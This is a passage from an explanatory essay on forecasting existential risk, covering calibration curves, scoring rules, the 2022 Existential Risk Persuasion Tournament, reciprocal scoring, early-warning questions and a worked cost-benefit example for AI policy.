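Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI matches or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and asks how quickly its performance declines on other kinds. One example is forecasting AI itself, where the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, that year. AI had solved one by November. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but repeated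 surprises in the same direction suggest that a good record on other subjects doesn't carry over to this one.

### From ordinary questions to extinction

Estimates of the chance that humanity will die out this century usually fall well below 10%, outside the range from which IARPA chose its questions. We could try to extend a calibration curve downwards. Le fits his with the equation

log[q/(1 − q)] = a + b × log[p/(1 − p)],

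where p is the market price and q is the frequency with which such events happen. If a is zero and b is 1, the prices are calibrated. For political contracts between two days and a month from closing, b was 1.83, which means prices stayed too close to 50%. For weather contracts in their last hour it was 0.69, which means they were too extreme. Taking a as zero and applying these corrections to a forecast of 1% turns it into 0.02% or 4%. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, so his data don't tell us whether either correction would work even for politics or weather at 1%, and nothing tells us which one would suit extinction.

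The Brier score barely distinguishes between such small probabilities. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% scores on average only 0.00008 worse per question than one who says 0.1%. Calibration checks also need large samples. If forecasters gave about 300 events a 0.1% chance and none happened, we could just reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that such events happen 1% of the time. AI forecasters could answer that many questions in an afternoon, but someone would have to find hundreds of rare events that would be settled soon and argue that they resemble human extinction.

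Taleb and his co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" for treating the risk of catastrophe like a sporting contest. Tetlock and colleagues replied that they had never claimed to measure such risks, and that IARPA had asked them to improve forecasts of ordinary events. They conceded that they expect their methods to help less and less as events get rarer, and said that nobody knows where the benefit runs out because nobody has tested it.

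Proper scoring rules can also stop rewarding honesty when the event is human extinction. If people are alive in 2100, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001, which is better than the 0.0036 for one who said 6%. If humanity is extinct by then, nobody will calculate the scores. Forecasters who expect payment only if humanity survives therefore do best by saying 0%, whatever they believe.

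### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the risks of human extinction. The experts specialised in AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or extinction risks in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams, and finally worked in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the median forecasts from the end of the tournament. The expert figures for each cause come from specialists in that cause.

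| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered disease | 1% | 0.01% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The groups' forecasts differed by a factor of two for a catastrophe, six for extinction and 100 for engineered diseases. Months of argument, with prizes for good reasoning, hardly brought them closer. We would expect the forecasts to converge if the groups had shared their evidence fully and trusted each other's judgement, so at least one group must have thought the other was reasoning badly.

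Superforecasters have the better record on ordinary questions, but experts know more about the particular dangers. In 2025, when many of the tournament's short-term questions had been settled, the institute looked for a way to choose between the two groups. It found no clear difference in the groups' overall accuracy, and no clear link between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimate of extinction risk. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This somewhat favours the experts on the question of AI, but someone can expect rapid progress and still think it harmless.

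A follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an extinction-scale AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many sceptics expected powerful AI eventually but thought that it would arrive more slowly, or that people would have time to respond. Few events before 2030 would have resolved much of the disagreement between the two groups.

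### Substitutes for an outcome

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose other things to score when the outcome will never arrive or will arrive too late. Their main proposal is reciprocal scoring, in which organisers recruit two panels of skilled forecasters, keep them apart, and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other panel's median forecast, M. If the penalty is the square of the error, forecasters do best by reporting their expected value of M.

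If you think the other panel is careful and has the same evidence as you, your best guess about its answer is your own best estimate of the risk, so you have a reason to work out that estimate properly. In an experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did on questions whose answers later became known.

The method gives people a reason to hide what they believe if they think the other panel has missed something. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but expects the other panel to say 1% will score best by answering 1%. The experiment can't rule this problem out for extinction, because it used short-term questions, on which everyone expects the facts to lead the other panel toward the truth. The best-scoring answer also depends on the choice of panel. It would have been 6% for a superforecaster rewarded for matching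 the 2022 experts, and 1% for an expert rewarded for matching the superforecasters. The organisers therefore have to decide which group of forecasters to believe, much as Venn had to decide which group of patients John Smith belonged to.

Early-warning questions ask about events that would happen well before a catastrophe and make it more or less likely. A useful one has to change people's minds. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a warning sign has a 30% chance of appearing by 2030, and that the risk of extinction is 12% if it appears and 2% if it doesn't. The overall risk is

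0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2% = 5%.

Learning whether the warning sign appears would lower the forecaster's expected Brier score for extinction by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.10², or 0.0021, out of 0.0475. Karger and colleagues want forecasters to look for questions where this gain is large. In 2030 an evaluator can score the 30% forecast for the sign, but not the 12% and 2% forecasts for extinction with and without it. A sceptic could also give the sign 30% but put those extinction risks at 1.7% and 0.7%, for an overall risk of 1%. Whether the sign appeared would then not show which of them was right. It can be strong evidence only if they disagree about how likely the sign is. If the sceptic gives it 5% and it appears, someone who had thought both equally credible should now favour the forecaster over the sceptic by 6 to 1.

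The institute used such an early-warning question in a 2025 study of biological risks. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. When researchers ran the test, a model that OpenAI had released in April 2025 had already passed it. The question revealed that most of the experts had misjudged how soon AI would reach this level, but whether the 1.5% estimate is right remains unknown.

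Alexander describes one way of checking such "if" forecasts. Researchers at the institute have AI systems forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game about the growth of civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, then compare each conditional forecast with how often the outcome occurred. A year earlier, AI systems had been noticeably worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Accurate forecasts of the game won't prove that the systems can forecast real events, though inaccurate ones would be a bad sign.

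Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose scoring explanations. On questions that will soon be settled, organisers can show an explanation to new forecasters and see whether their accuracy improves. On questions about extinction, organisers can only ask people to predict which explanations another panel will find most insightful. This method rewards arguments that skilled readers respect, and in 2022 experts and superforecasters apparently respected different arguments.

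### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. They consider three ways of getting a probability. Insurers count similar past cases, but there are none for extinction by AI. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones because they understand the physics, but no comparable theory connects today's AI with human extinction. That leaves personal judgement, which they think gains false authority when people write it as a number. A forecaster's record on ordinary questions doesn't make that judgement reliable, because it can't show skill at judging very rare events. They also think that a government should justify restrictions on people's freedom with reasons those people could accept,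 rather than with an expert's hunch.

Even in the best case, a frequency covers only some extinction risks. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reasoned from humanity's survival so far that the risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century. The calculation applies only to dangers that have been present all along, such as volcanoes, and not to technologies a few years old.

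Tetlock and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that governments can't prepare for every danger, so they have to set priorities based on probabilities, whether or not anyone writes them down. They add that demanding action against any imaginable catastrophe gives a veto to whoever tells the most frightening story. They ask what a prudent American president would have done differently in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had had good forecasting records.

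They separate the accuracy of a forecast from the decision about when to sound an alarm. In their illustration, when forecasters catch half of all real threats, a superforecaster also raises alarms for about 16% of harmless ones, and an ordinary forecaster for about 31%. Those figures come from questions in the 10% to 90% range. If they held for dangers of which only one in 1,000 was real, about one in 320 of the superforecaster's alarms would be genuine, compared with one in 620 of the ordinary forecaster's. Relying on the superforecaster would halve the number of false alarms, but a government would still have to respond to hundreds of them for each real threat.

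An invented policy shows how much depends on the number. Suppose strict international limits on AI would cost the world £10 trillion and reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. Monitoring AI laboratories would cost £10 billion and reduce it by a thousandth. Count only the 8 billion people alive now, and suppose governments will pay up to £2 million to prevent one death. If the risk is 0.1%, the limits prevent

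8 billion × 0.1% × 1/10 = 800,000 deaths

on average, at £12.5 million each.

| Risk of extinction from AI | Cost per death prevented, limits | Cost per death prevented, monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £12.5 million | £1.25 million |
| 1% | £1.25 million | £125,000 |
| 10% | £125,000 | £12,500 |

Governments should reject the limits at 0.1% and accept them at 10%. The break-even probability is 0.625%, which lies between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, so the right policy in this example depends on the dispute left unresolved in 2022. Monitoring is worth its cost in every row. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this, which make sense across a wide range of estimates and bring benefits even if the risk is negligible. People can agree on such policies without settling the probability, as with London's flexible wall.

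But governments still have to accept or reject the limits, and a wide range of estimates doesn't support either choice. A government that rejects them because the estimates are unreliable acts as if it believed that the risk was below 0.625%, or that the limits would reduce it by less than a tenth. The estimate of that reduction deserves as much suspicion as the estimate of the risk, and no tournament has scored forecasts of it either. If the limits reduced the risk by only a hundredth, they would be worth imposing only if the risk were above 6.25%.
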